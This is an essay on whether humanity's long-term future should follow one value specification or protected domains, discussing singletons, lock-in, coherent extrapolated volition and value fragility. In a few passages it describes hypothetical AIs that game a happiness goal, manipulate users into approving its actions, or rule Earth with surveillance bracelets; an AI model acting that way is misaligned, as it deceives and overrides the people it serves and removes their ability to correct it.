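# One shared path for humanity or many protected domains: hedging against mistaken values

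## What the choice is between

Most debate about humanity's long-term future is about what people should aim for. A narrower debate is about how to minimize the damage if they aim for the wrong thing. It draws on moral philosophy, political theory and research on artificial intelligence (AI), and mostly concerns decisions that nobody has yet had to make.

Suppose a civilisation can build ships that reach other stars. The ships carry machines that will build settlements, and the machines need instructions on how many people to raise, what laws those people will live under, whether to leave some planets wild, and what to do with the energy of a star that no one lives near. Someone has to write these instructions before launch and may get them wrong. A correction sent afterwards would take years or centuries to arrive, and the settlers might ignore it.

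*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, finds it plausible that a group holding a star system could defend it even against a much richer attacker. The distances are enormous, and a defender could hide behind dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker came for. The first division of space might then last indefinitely. A civilisation that stays at home could also make its early choices permanent if it hands its major decisions to very capable AI, since digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and reload an early version to check that their goals have not drifted. All of this is conjecture about technology that does not exist, but if it is even roughly right, the initial instructions could remain in force for a very long time.

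### How the instructions can be wrong

A value specification is the statement or procedure that fixes what a civilisation, or the AI acting for it, tries to bring about. It can be a list of principles, a mathematical function that scores outcomes, or a method for finding the goals later. One such method is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of proposals for a world transformed by AI, distinguishes visions that specify a destination from those that specify a "generator", a process meant to yield good results, whatever they turn out to be. A generator leaves more room for ignorance, but it can still be wrong because someone has to decide, for instance, whether the process consults only living humans or also animals and digital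 minds.

The most obvious error is to choose the wrong values. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) reviews how ethical theories differ in ranking the paths that civilisation might take. Some theories add up everyone's quality of life, some take the average, and some give priority to the worst off. Theories that put most weight on suffering could even count human population growth as bad. Animal welfare is a clear example of the disagreement. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and Baum and colleagues think it plausible that the present world has negative value overall once animal welfare counts. If animals matter, a civilisation that maximised human welfare, with factory farms on every settled planet, would have caused a moral catastrophe even though it had stated its goal exactly as it intended.

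People can also hold the right values and state them badly. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Tegmark (2017) gives the stock example of an AI told to maximise the happiness that people report, which could comply by putting everyone on a morphine drip. Collecting more evidence about what people want may not solve this problem. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) points out that a person may choose one option over another out of deep conviction, whim, social pressure or misunderstanding, and that the record of the choice looks the same in every case.

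Spizzirri also claims that some values cannot be combined in a single formula. A utility function gives every outcome a number, which ranks all outcomes from worst to best. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure, and if he was right, no such ranking exists. One reply is to keep several scores and discard an option only if another beats it on all of them. Spizzirri answers that this postpones the problem, since somebody still has to pick one of the remaining options, and the scores do not determine which. This part of the argument depends on Berlin's view, which is influential but disputed, though the point about ambiguous choices does not.

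Finally, a specification can be right when people write it but go wrong later because nobody can revise it. Spizzirri gives the example of a rule that an AI must obtain consent before any consequential act. When the rule is written, consent means the user's explicit approval. Years later, the AI has become part of its users' lives, and they approve almost anything it suggests because its training favoured behaviour that makes users trusting. The AI still complies with the rule as written, because the rule's makers had no reason to distinguish approval from unmanipulated approval. Spizzirri argues that the danger of specifications lies in what he calls closure, the moment when a specification stops updating from the process it governs.

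That seems right but incomplete. People who can still amend their instructions can fix bad drafting and even bad values, but only if they notice the error, and people with bad values often see nothing wrong. People may also change good instructions for the worse, so those who think they have found something worth keeping have a motive to make it hard to change.

### Paths, domains and permanence

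On a shared path, one value specification governs nearly all of humanity's resources. A protected domain is a territory, community or share of resources that is guaranteed to one value system and shielded from the others. A domain can be something other than a place, such as a fixed fraction of every star's energy.

Either arrangement can be more or less permanent. Entrenchment means deliberately making a rule or guarantee hard to repeal, as the drafters of constitutions do. Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or shares of power become effectively permanent, and it can happen without anyone planning it. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who first secures power for ten years, uses that time to find a way to hold on for twenty more, and during those twenty gains AI that can keep the regime in place indefinitely. According to the paper, lock-in this century is at least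 as likely as human extinction. The paper supports this claim by describing mechanisms, but does not estimate the probability.

The difference between entrenchment and lock-in matters because guarantees seem to need some permanence. A right that any majority can abolish protects little, while a permanent ban on permanent rules contradicts itself. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* suggests making the framework hard to revise but still revisable, though it acknowledges that a high enough threshold turns "hard to change" into "locked in". For example, a guarantee that only a nine-tenths vote can repeal is formally just entrenched, but it is locked in if the group that benefits from it always controls more than a tenth of the votes.

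### Who rules, and whose values get resources

Arguments about one path or many often treat two questions as one: how many agencies hold final power, and how many value systems get resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a single final power. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. The definition does not specify a singleton's purpose, and Bostrom stresses that a singleton could contain a great variety of people pursuing different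 goals, as a liberal state does.

The two questions therefore have four combinations of answers.

| | One value system gets nearly everything | Several value systems get resources |
|---|---|---|
| **One agency holds final power** | A world dictator who spends everything on temples to one god | The sectors run by Tegmark's benevolent dictator |
| **Several agencies hold final power** | Rival states that profess the same ideology | Independent groups that divide space and pursue different ends |

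Tegmark's scenario is more instructive than the temple-building dictator because it separates the two questions. A superintelligent AI runs the Earth and makes everyone wear a bracelet through which it can watch, sedate or execute them. It also divides the planet into sectors and lets people choose among them. One sector offers education, another art, another parties, and another a life of growing one's own food without the risk of famine. In each of the many religious sectors, the AI strictly enforces the rules of one religion.

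The rules that apply in every sector include bans on harming other people, making weapons and trying to build a rival superintelligence. Each sector may add local rules, and a person who breaks one can usually choose between the local punishment and permanent banishment. Tegmark imagines two women who become lovers in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. They can either go to prison or leave for good, in which case they will never see their friends again unless the friends leave too. The AI teaches every child in every sector that other sectors exist and that they are free to move.

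The sectors look like protected domains to the people who live in them, but they exist because the AI's makers gave it a goal that includes human diversity, and the AI shaped them. Tegmark therefore describes a shared path at the top with protected domains underneath. An error in the AI's definition of human flourishing would reach every sector at once, and the inhabitants could not correct it. Some of them already want more say over their society but keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Others are outraged by what happens in neighbouring sectors and long to impose their own moral code everywhere. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of the book for the Future of Life Institute, describes the scenario in one line that mentions the AI's strict rules but not the sectors, so anyone who read only that line would think this world had one way of life.

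Conversely, rival states can share an ideology. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a river island on their common border while both governments professed Marxism-Leninism and accused each other of betraying it. They were two final powers with the same official doctrine, which did not keep them at peace. Bostrom allows that if all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, they would together count as a single agency, and so as a singleton, even without a government. But he also holds that every singleton can solve global coordination problems. States that fight each other over territory cannot, so they remain separate powers.

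In the remaining case, several groups settle space and none has authority over the others. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes them dividing territory roughly in proportion to the power they hold when settlement begins, after which some might produce great value and others very little. It is unclear whether guaranteed domains could survive without a common authority. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that a right to leave a domain means little unless a higher authority can overrule whoever wants to keep people in, and that nobody could then leave the reach of that authority.

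### Losing the future and wasting it

People who call a shared path a gamble may mean that humanity might not survive, or that it might survive but make far less of the future than it could have. The philosopher MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, treats the expected value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the value of what follows if it does. Forethought's companion post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, counts humanity as failing to survive if, in the near term, it gets locked into a future of near-zero value, even if people are still alive in it.

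In MacAskill's illustration, the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving future would have 10% of the value of the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% times 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% times the missing 90%), or 36 times as much. He says the figures are close to his own views, and the result depends heavily on them. Someone who expected surviving futures to reach 90% of the best feasible value would conclude that removing threats to survival adds more.

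A shared path can improve humanity's chance of survival but lower the value of its future. Bostrom warns that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad", which could apply to either extinction or a less valuable future. But he also says a singleton could stop arms races that could end in extinction, so unity might make humanity safer while leaving its values more exposed to a single error. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a numerical example in which small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

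The paper splits the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with the subscript b for the baseline and x for the action. The change in expected value is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

If the future without the world government is worth 1 when humanity survives, the survival part is (1 − 0.99) × 1, a gain of 0.01, and the other part is 1 × (0.95 − 1), a loss of 0.05. The world government is therefore worse by 0.04. The two options would tie if the risk of extinction were 5% instead of 1%, and the government would be better if the risk were above 5%. The example shows that an arrangement can be safer for survival and still worse overall. Because all the inputs are stipulated, it cannot show that an actual world government would be a bad choice.

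### The three positions

Those who favour one path want humanity to settle on a single set of values, or a single procedure for finding one, and to direct nearly all its resources accordingly. They would guard against error by specifying those values carefully and correcting them for as long as they can.

Those who favour protected domains want to guarantee that different value systems will each govern a share of the future, much as Robert Nozick's framework for utopia leaves people free to form different communities. No group could impose its values on all the others. Many versions add an exit right, which guarantees that people can leave a domain and be received somewhere else.

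Those who favour postponement want humanity to keep both options open while it learns more. Some propose a long reflection, a period of safety in which people work out their values before making any irreversible decision.

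## The case for one shared path

Most people who favour a shared path don't claim to know yet which values it should follow. They argue that a divided humanity would handle some dangers badly and that competition would slowly destroy what people care about. They also argue that careful thought would lead most people to the same values or that, if it didn't, humanity could still commit to a method for finding its values before knowing what they are. The arguments about danger and competition support a single final power, but only the arguments about reflection and method support a single value specification.

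### Problems that call for a common authority

Some problems persist because each party does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do. Bostrom lists four that may have no solution while many independent agencies hold final power. Arms races cost a great deal even when they do not end in catastrophe. A race to settle space could use up resources that everyone might have shared, as the economist Robin Hanson predicts in a model of uncoordinated colonisation. A state or small elite with a decisive technological lead could take enormous resources for itself and harm everyone else. Bostrom concedes that the winner might then form a singleton, but he thinks one set up beforehand could share the gains more fairly. Evolution among competing groups could also lead civilisation to a terrible outcome.

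States can sign treaties to deal with such problems, but there is no court above them to enforce the terms. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi gives an example that draws on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war. Two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war over disputed territory. They could divide the territory in that proportion and avoid fighting. But the favoured country would then be stronger and could make new demands. Foreseeing this, the weaker country may prefer to fight now. A singleton could enforce the original bargain, as national courts enforce business contracts.

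Groups without a ruler sometimes solve problems of this kind. Assadi cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose examples include the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s they limited licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots, far enough apart that they did not interfere with one another. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved to the next one each day, and the fishers policed the system themselves. On a larger scale, governments agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world government to force them. Future technology might make such agreements easier. Assadi mentions deposits that a cheating state would forfeit, reliable lie detectors, and robots that rival states build together to enforce a treaty.

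Defenders of the singleton can reply that a government can hide a weapon, whereas a fisher sees at once who is sitting in his spot. Assadi himself describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write inspection software for nuclear disarmament that would cheat while looking honest to expert readers. The winning program could pass an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Cooperation without a ruler seems to work best where members can spot cheating and can survive the cheating they miss. Where either condition fails, the case for a common authority is strong, but the ozone agreement suggests that some global problems meet both.

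A bad singleton would be worse than a bad state, partly because there would be no other states to limit the damage. When a state today ruins its economy, its rivals overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and foreign technology gradually spreads into it. Its citizens can point to better-run countries when they demand reform, and other states may intervene. Bostrom acknowledges that none of this would happen under a bad singleton. He replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders. It might also stay almost invisible, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and leaving the rest to its inhabitants.

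That reply helps only if the singleton is good. A bad one would have a strong reason to get rid of societies that made it look worse by comparison. Accepting the reply also means giving up on a single set of values, because the arrangement it recommends is close to Tegmark's sectors, with one authority over many ways of life.

How the authority came about would matter too. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be costly and dangerous, but adds that trying to prevent one could be as well. Assadi points out that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar acceleration could take a country that starts at 15%, roughly where he puts China and the United States, to about 95%, which might be enough to conquer the world. A singleton formed this way would start with the values of whoever happened to grow fastest, and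 fast growth is no evidence that those values are right.

### Competition and the erosion of values

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes worlds in which technology keeps advancing while everything that makes life worth living disappears. People who only work outcompete those who spend time on play, art or friendship. Minds hand over more and more of their functions to efficient specialised modules until, perhaps, nobody conscious is left. This could happen even if no one wanted it. Bostrom argues that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent it, by changing which traits help those who have them to multiply.

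Assadi calls such an outcome an evolutionary future, meaning one where competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. By this definition, the outcome need not be bad. His historical example is farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet the early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects that it was not really a mistake, since nobody chose it.

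Competition could shape the distant future in two ways. If technology eventually stopped improving, the practices that gave an advantage at that point might stay dominant forever, because no new invention would displace them. Or competition might change the competitors' values, so that even if they later became free to choose, they would choose differently from the people who started out. Assadi imagines digital minds that copy themselves and adapt to their jobs, becoming more focused, more devoted to work or more afraid of failing at it. Settlers in space might lose every goal except claiming more territory and making more settlers, because those who used resources for anything else would fall behind.

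This can seem remote today, when countries keep many practices that make them less competitive. Many governments restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and cheap energy would make them more competitive. Constitutions and religions last for centuries without any obvious advantage over their rivals. Assadi replies that modern conditions may be unusual. Most people now live well above subsistence, but if wealth can grow only so far and population keeps rising, that margin will shrink. Technology also changes so fast that the practices best suited to one period have no time to spread before the next begins. If change slowed down, the most competitive practices could have time to spread.

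He identifies three conditions, any one of which might keep humanity in control:

- a world government that could ban practices that are profitable or militarily useful but that nobody wants in the long run;
- coordination among independent groups strong enough to achieve the same result by agreement;
- an advantage of defence over attack so strong that a group could ignore its competitors and still survive.

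Assuming that an evolutionary future is certain if all three are missing, Assadi derives a lower bound on its probability, where the vertical bar means "given":

The probability of an evolutionary future is at least the product of three probabilities: that there is no world government, that there is no strong coordination given no world government, and that there is no strong defensive advantage given neither world government nor strong coordination.

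This is only a lower bound because a world government makes choice possible but doesn't guarantee it. The government might neglect the problem or collapse. Assadi puts no numbers into the formula, but as an illustration, someone who assigned a probability of one half to each factor would get a bound of 12.5%. The formula assumes that humanity survives, so a 20% chance of extinction would lower the bound to 10%. To get below 1% with equal factors, someone would have to be at least 78% confident of each condition in turn, assuming that the others had already failed. That is a lot of confidence to have about the distant future, which supports Assadi's modest conclusion that ruling out an evolutionary future would be a serious mistake.

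The most interesting condition for people who favour protected domains is the defensive advantage. Assadi suggests the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean, as a possible precedent. Until ships improved, the sea kept farmers away, so the Andamanese could keep a way of life that would have lost out on the mainland. Distances in space might protect settlers in the same way. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. Settlers who cared about something unprofitable could compete hard at first, claim their territory and then live as they pleased.

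If defence is that strong, domains could keep their values with no ruler above them, and the argument from competition would be much weaker. But the strategy requires people to give up present consumption for a very distant reward. It also works only if their values survive the competitive phase, and competition can change what people value. Finally, a strong outer border doesn't prevent rivalry inside it, so a star system with a thousand competing groups has the same problem on a smaller scale.

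Someone who accepts that competition will shape the future might still doubt that humanity should try to stop it. Evolution has produced many good things, and writers disagree about how good life in an evolutionary future would be. Assadi answers that fitness and goodness are different properties, so it would be strange if they always went together, and that even a decent future could fall far short of the best one. But he warns that stopping competition could also bring serious risks. Moving towards world government increases the risk of global tyranny, and Hanson suspects that a government without rivals would decay as old legal systems and old software do. A decision to stop competition also may not achieve much if competition matters more to history than anyone's decisions do.

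For these reasons Assadi does not recommend a world government, and he suggests in a footnote that coordination among independent groups may be more promising. A defender of the shared path could respond by asking only for an authority that bans the most destructive forms of competition and otherwise leaves people alone. This seems to be the strongest version of the argument. It is a strong objection to domains that have no common authority, no firm agreements and no natural defences. But such an authority needs agreement only on a short list of prohibitions, and its subjects could disagree about everything else.

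### Whether reflection leads to one view

The argument from convergence, by contrast, supports a single set of values. If careful reflection would bring most people to the same correct moral view, reserving a galaxy for some other view would waste it. It would also hardly matter who was in charge, since even a dictator would eventually discover what was valuable and pursue it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, reports that a surprising number of people who read earlier drafts believed something like this.

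According to the essay, the case for one shared path requires convergence that is widespread among people with power, accurate, and motivating. These people must also want to do what is best, whatever it turns out to be, because only that motivation would reliably move them from their present values to the correct ones. Someone who helps the poor and happens to believe that this is best may carry on in the same way after learning that something else is better, while someone who wants to do what is best will change course.

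Moral convergence looks plausible for several reasons. People with very different philosophies agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Many moral disputes stem from disagreements about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Assadi makes the same point about a socialist and a conservative, who may differ mainly over which policies work. Attitudes to slavery, women and civil rights have improved in much of the world over the past few centuries. Superintelligent advisers could also correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning far better than any human teacher.

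Forethought thinks the present agreement is shallow. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on it without agreeing on what it is for. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks getting what one wants is what matters would both cure diseases first. But once they had the technology to perfect a life, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second might regard as worse than an ordinary life. Agreement also comes partly from pressure. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, after the United States government had pressed the church to give it up, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

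According to the essay, longer reflection could push people's views further apart, just as two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Future people could also redesign their own minds and consult AI advisers with different training, which would give their views many more ways to diverge.

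The comparison shows how views could drift apart, but it assumes that the walkers have no common destination. People who all head for the same hill get closer as they walk. Past moral progress may not show that there is such a hill because, as Forethought points out, people with modern values will naturally judge that history has moved in the right direction. The movement may have depended on who won certain wars or on what suits an industrial economy, and a world in which human labour has no economic value might not favour the same attitudes. Groups that suffered discrimination also argued, marched and went on strike for themselves. Chickens cannot do that, and digital minds might be built with no inclination to complain.

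Whether people would tend to converge on one moral view depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, wise people might well discover these truths, though the truths could be strange and demanding. Some philosophers think a sincere moral belief always carries some motivation. If so, people may avoid learning facts that would make them act against their own interests, much as people dislike lectures about how much they should give to charity. Others think a person can hold a moral belief without being motivated by it, in which case a whole society could agree on what is right without acting any differently.

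If anti-realists are right, there is no independent moral truth to discover. Forethought concentrates on subjectivism, the view that right and wrong depend on a person's own preferences, perhaps after some idealising process. Motivation is then less of a problem, but agreement is harder to explain because so many details, which the essay calls free parameters, are left open. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain most of it, and what kind of brain or computer produces those experiences most efficiently. They must also decide how to reflect, including how much weight to give to intuition as against simplicity, and how far they are willing to move from where they began. Forethought compares the chance that shared human preferences would settle all this to the chance of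 two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

This argument relies on the claim that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the available value. If most pleasant and free societies came close to the best, two utilitarians could disagree about the details and lose little. The argument also depends on people answering the open questions separately, but shared biology and culture might lead them to answer many of these questions alike. Assadi, too, thinks subjectivism makes convergence less likely but does not rule it out. Realists can add that having a good experience might incline a person to believe it is good, which would provide both the agreement and the motivation. Forethought allows for this possibility but still considers full convergence unlikely.

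Defenders of convergence sometimes argue that even weak altruism might end up directing most resources, because a person who already has everything can spend the next trillion on other people. Billionaires' behaviour gives little support to this argument. Forethought estimates that they have about $16 trillion in total, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Someone who wants ever more galaxies, or ever more shrines to himself, also might never run out of selfish uses for money.

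If views don't converge, a shared path would be very valuable to those whose values it followed and nearly worthless to many others, which seems to give everyone a reason to seize control of it. Forethought replies that people should act mostly as if the views of humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge, because people's efforts would achieve more if that were true. In its example, a person with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still secure only a tiny fraction of the value that total control would bring. If views do converge, the same person could probably do more good by slightly improving everyone's prospects.

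If the optimists are right that reflection leads everyone to the correct view, people in separate domains could also reflect, reach that view, and use their resources to serve it. Division would then be wasteful only where a domain had fixed its values in advance or kept its members from thinking freely. So the argument supports freedom to reflect and counts against entrenching bad values, but it gives little reason to put everyone under one value specification. Forethought itself places more hope in a minority who converge on the right values and then trade with everyone else.

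### Committing to a procedure

Even if nobody knows the right values, humanity could commit to a way of finding them. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal of this kind. Yudkowsky complains that people who want to program an AI with a few great moral principles never ask what would happen if they had chosen the wrong ones. He instead proposes an AI that works out what people would want under better conditions.

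The AI starts by extrapolating from each person's present wishes. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Although Fred chose box A, in a natural sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this deeper wish his volition. Harder cases involve more than a missing fact. Fred might plan to kill Steve because he hates him, while telling himself that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI would not count the murder as part of his volition.

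The AI does this for everyone and carries it much further. It predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky includes the last condition because people form their views in company, and a prediction of what someone would conclude alone would leave most of that out. He also wants the AI to keep track of how reliable each extrapolation is, since an answer may be too distant for the person to understand today, may contradict itself or may depend on things the AI cannot predict.

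Next, the AI looks for wishes that cohere across humanity and acts only on those. Unlike in a majority vote, strength and clarity count, so a strong and settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Where people's future wishes depend on decisions they have not yet made, the AI should keep their options open and wait.

The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that humanity's distant descendants would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that no one alive can follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. The rule is a sensible precaution because a mistaken veto usually does less harm than a mistaken command, but an AI that wrongly forbade a cure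 or a rescue would still do serious harm.

If human wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI must leave the question open rather than guess. It should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in an orderly way, so that everyone can see the attempt has failed. If the extrapolation works, the result may replace the procedure itself, since humanity might prefer a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. Yudkowsky writes that the rules change if people object strongly, and change in advance if it is predictable that they will.

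Yudkowsky also considers a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before anyone irrevocably started the process, and answer only yes or no. He leaves open whether this is a good idea. He asks what Americans in 1800 would have thought of America in 2000, and thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Any future with real moral progress will contain something that horrifies people today. If the judge rejected every outcome that shocked him, he would therefore block the progress that the procedure is meant to discover, but he would be no safeguard if nothing shocked him.

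Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky makes the rules about coherence and vetoes optional, because they might make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first version. For example, if people can change the rules only by compromise, they will find it almost impossible to abolish the requirement to compromise. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later description on a reference site about AI, restores the condition that most extrapolated humans would want the same thing. It presents the plan as one for people who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI with complicated targets.

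### What the programmers still decide

Committing to a procedure partly answers the charge of gambling. The programmers do not have to be right about animals, equality or the good life, because the procedure's result could override their views. Yudkowsky tests its fairness by imagining terrorists who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake. He asks what advice he would give them, knowing that they would reject anything that presupposed his own values. He could hardly tell them to program in liberal democracy, but he could tell them to distrust their present opinions, consider what they would think if they knew more, and include everyone else in the extrapolation. He thinks the terrorists would give him the same advice. The procedure therefore has an advantage over any list of principles, since people who disagree about almost everything might accept it.

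But the programmers still have to define the starting conditions, and Yudkowsky admits that these may have a huge effect. Different definitions of volition might all lead to the same result, or each might lead to a different result that looks best by that definition's standard. He would accept this so long as the result is a good place to live. But someone has to judge what counts as good, and the procedure was supposed to make that judgement.

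The order of the steps could also matter. A commenter on the forum post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that the more an AI extrapolates, the harder it becomes to find agreement, and would combine everyone's present wishes before extrapolating. That might yield more agreement, but it would also give today's prejudices more influence over the result. Someone has to choose the order before the AI can calculate humanity's extrapolated volition, so the choice cannot be based on that volition.

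There is also no neutral way to choose whose wishes count at the start. Yudkowsky would begin with the humans alive today and let them decide later whether to include chimpanzees. The chimpanzees would be safe if people came to care about them on reflection, but otherwise they would have had no say in a decision about their own fate. A programmer who included them from the beginning would also be making a moral choice.

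Yudkowsky also argues directly against starting with protected domains. He considers a proposal for an AI that gives each individual what that individual would want on reflection, and leaves people to form groups if they choose. He objects that the programmers would have to decide who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another, and that no one could revise those rules afterwards. He calls the move from a collective procedure to an individual one a one-way hatch, because humanity could not reverse it.

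This is a good objection to domains with unalterable ground rules, but a weaker one to domains whose members share a procedure for amending the rules, although such a procedure brings back some collective authority. A collective start can be just as hard to reverse. If the extrapolated majority chose to abolish the minority's rights, or gave the AI permanent instructions, it might be impossible to undo that choice. Yudkowsky knowingly accepts the danger of majority tyranny, partly because he expects the majority to correct his mistakes.

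The AI stops when people's extrapolated wishes conflict or when it cannot predict them, but this visible failure gives only limited protection, because an extrapolation can be clear and stable but still wrong. If the method exaggerated a bias that nearly everyone shares, the extrapolated wishes would agree strongly, and the AI would have no reason to stop. Careful testing might catch some of these errors, but the testers would need some independent idea of what a correct answer looks like.

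So the procedure makes the gamble smaller, but what remains depends on the people who write the starting conditions and on how far the AI is allowed to act. If Forethought is right about the free parameters, extrapolated humans will agree on little beyond avoiding extinction, torture and similar disasters. An AI that required strong agreement before acting would then prevent those disasters and leave most of the future undecided. That would be fairly safe, but it would not direct humanity's resources towards any one goal. For the AI to do more, its makers would have to lower the level of agreement it required, and so decide how many dissenters it could overrule.

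## The case for protected domains

People who favour protected domains do not want any one goal to direct most of humanity's resources, whoever chooses it. Their case has four premises:

1. Any value specification that people choose now is probably wrong.
2. A small error in a specification can cost most of the value that the future could have had.
3. Limiting the resources that each specification controls limits the loss when it is wrong.
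4. Nobody has the authority to impose one specification on everyone.

If all four claims are true, humanity has good reason to guarantee shares of the future to different value systems. The claim about authority does not depend on the others. Someone who knew exactly which values were correct could still lack the authority to force them on people. A person could also want to hedge against mistaken values without seeing anything wrong with force.

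### Why present values are probably wrong

Most people born since the invention of farming have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that these practices came from prevailing moral beliefs, not a lack of resources, and that often even the victims did not find them obviously wrong. Anyone writing a value specification in such a society would probably have included that society's moral errors without noticing, and people today have no obvious reason to think they would avoid doing the same.

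People with many different moral outlooks also think the present world is badly wrong, for different reasons. Opponents of abortion object to more than 70 million abortions a year. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Most religions teach that the majority of people follow the wrong faith, and many socialists object above all to extreme inequality. Some of these outlooks contradict one another, so at least some of these people are mistaken, and anyone writing a single specification would have to choose between their views.

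Philosophers have not found a formula to settle such disputes. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reviews proofs that seem to show that no formal definition of a good outcome for a population can respect all of people's strong ethical intuitions. If a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, the best future might contain vast numbers of people whose lives are only modestly good. If we instead count only the wellbeing above some threshold in each life and subtract any shortfall, a future full of happy but very short lives could have negative value. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have objective functions in the strict mathematical sense.

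The theorems show that every formal theory conflicts with some strong intuition. The intuition may be wrong rather than the theory, but the conflicts still make it unlikely that anyone could write down a specification today and be justifiably confident in it. In *Better Futures*, the collection that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) writes that "committing today to some particular vision would be a great mistake." He takes this as a reason to keep many futures open, though that does not necessarily require guaranteeing anyone a permanent domain.

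### How a small flaw could cost most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe what they call a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live in it at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. This society could still contain a serious moral error, even though many people would call it close to ideal. Its inhabitants might own digital minds as property and treat them much worse than they should, or give them the vote and soon become a small minority. They might fill the galaxy with blissful machines, which would be a mistake if knowledge and friendship also matter, or devote it to striving and achievement, which would be a mistake if only pleasant experience matters. Perhaps nobody would notice the error, since everyone would be getting what they wanted.

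Moorhouse and MacAskill explain this fragility with a simple model in which the value of the future is a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. One low score makes the whole product low, so a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. In their example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.021.

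In this model a civilisation can lose most of the value without making any large mistake. If it scored 0.9 on each of ten factors, the product would be 0.9^10, or about 0.35. To reach half the maximum, it would need about 0.93 on every factor.

Random scores give worse results. If N factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their expected product is 2^−N, or about 0.03 for five factors. A future at the 99.9th percentile would reach about 0.48, so the average future would achieve roughly a fifteenth of what was feasible.

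These results depend on multiplying the scores. If more friendship could make up for less knowledge, adding would be more appropriate, and a civilisation that scored 0.9 on everything would achieve 90% of the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying with the analogy of someone whose life goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose overall wellbeing might be closer to the median than to that of the most fortunate people. That seems right about severe depression, but someone who never learns to enjoy music can still have an excellent life. Nobody has shown whether moral errors are more like severe depression or more like not enjoying music.

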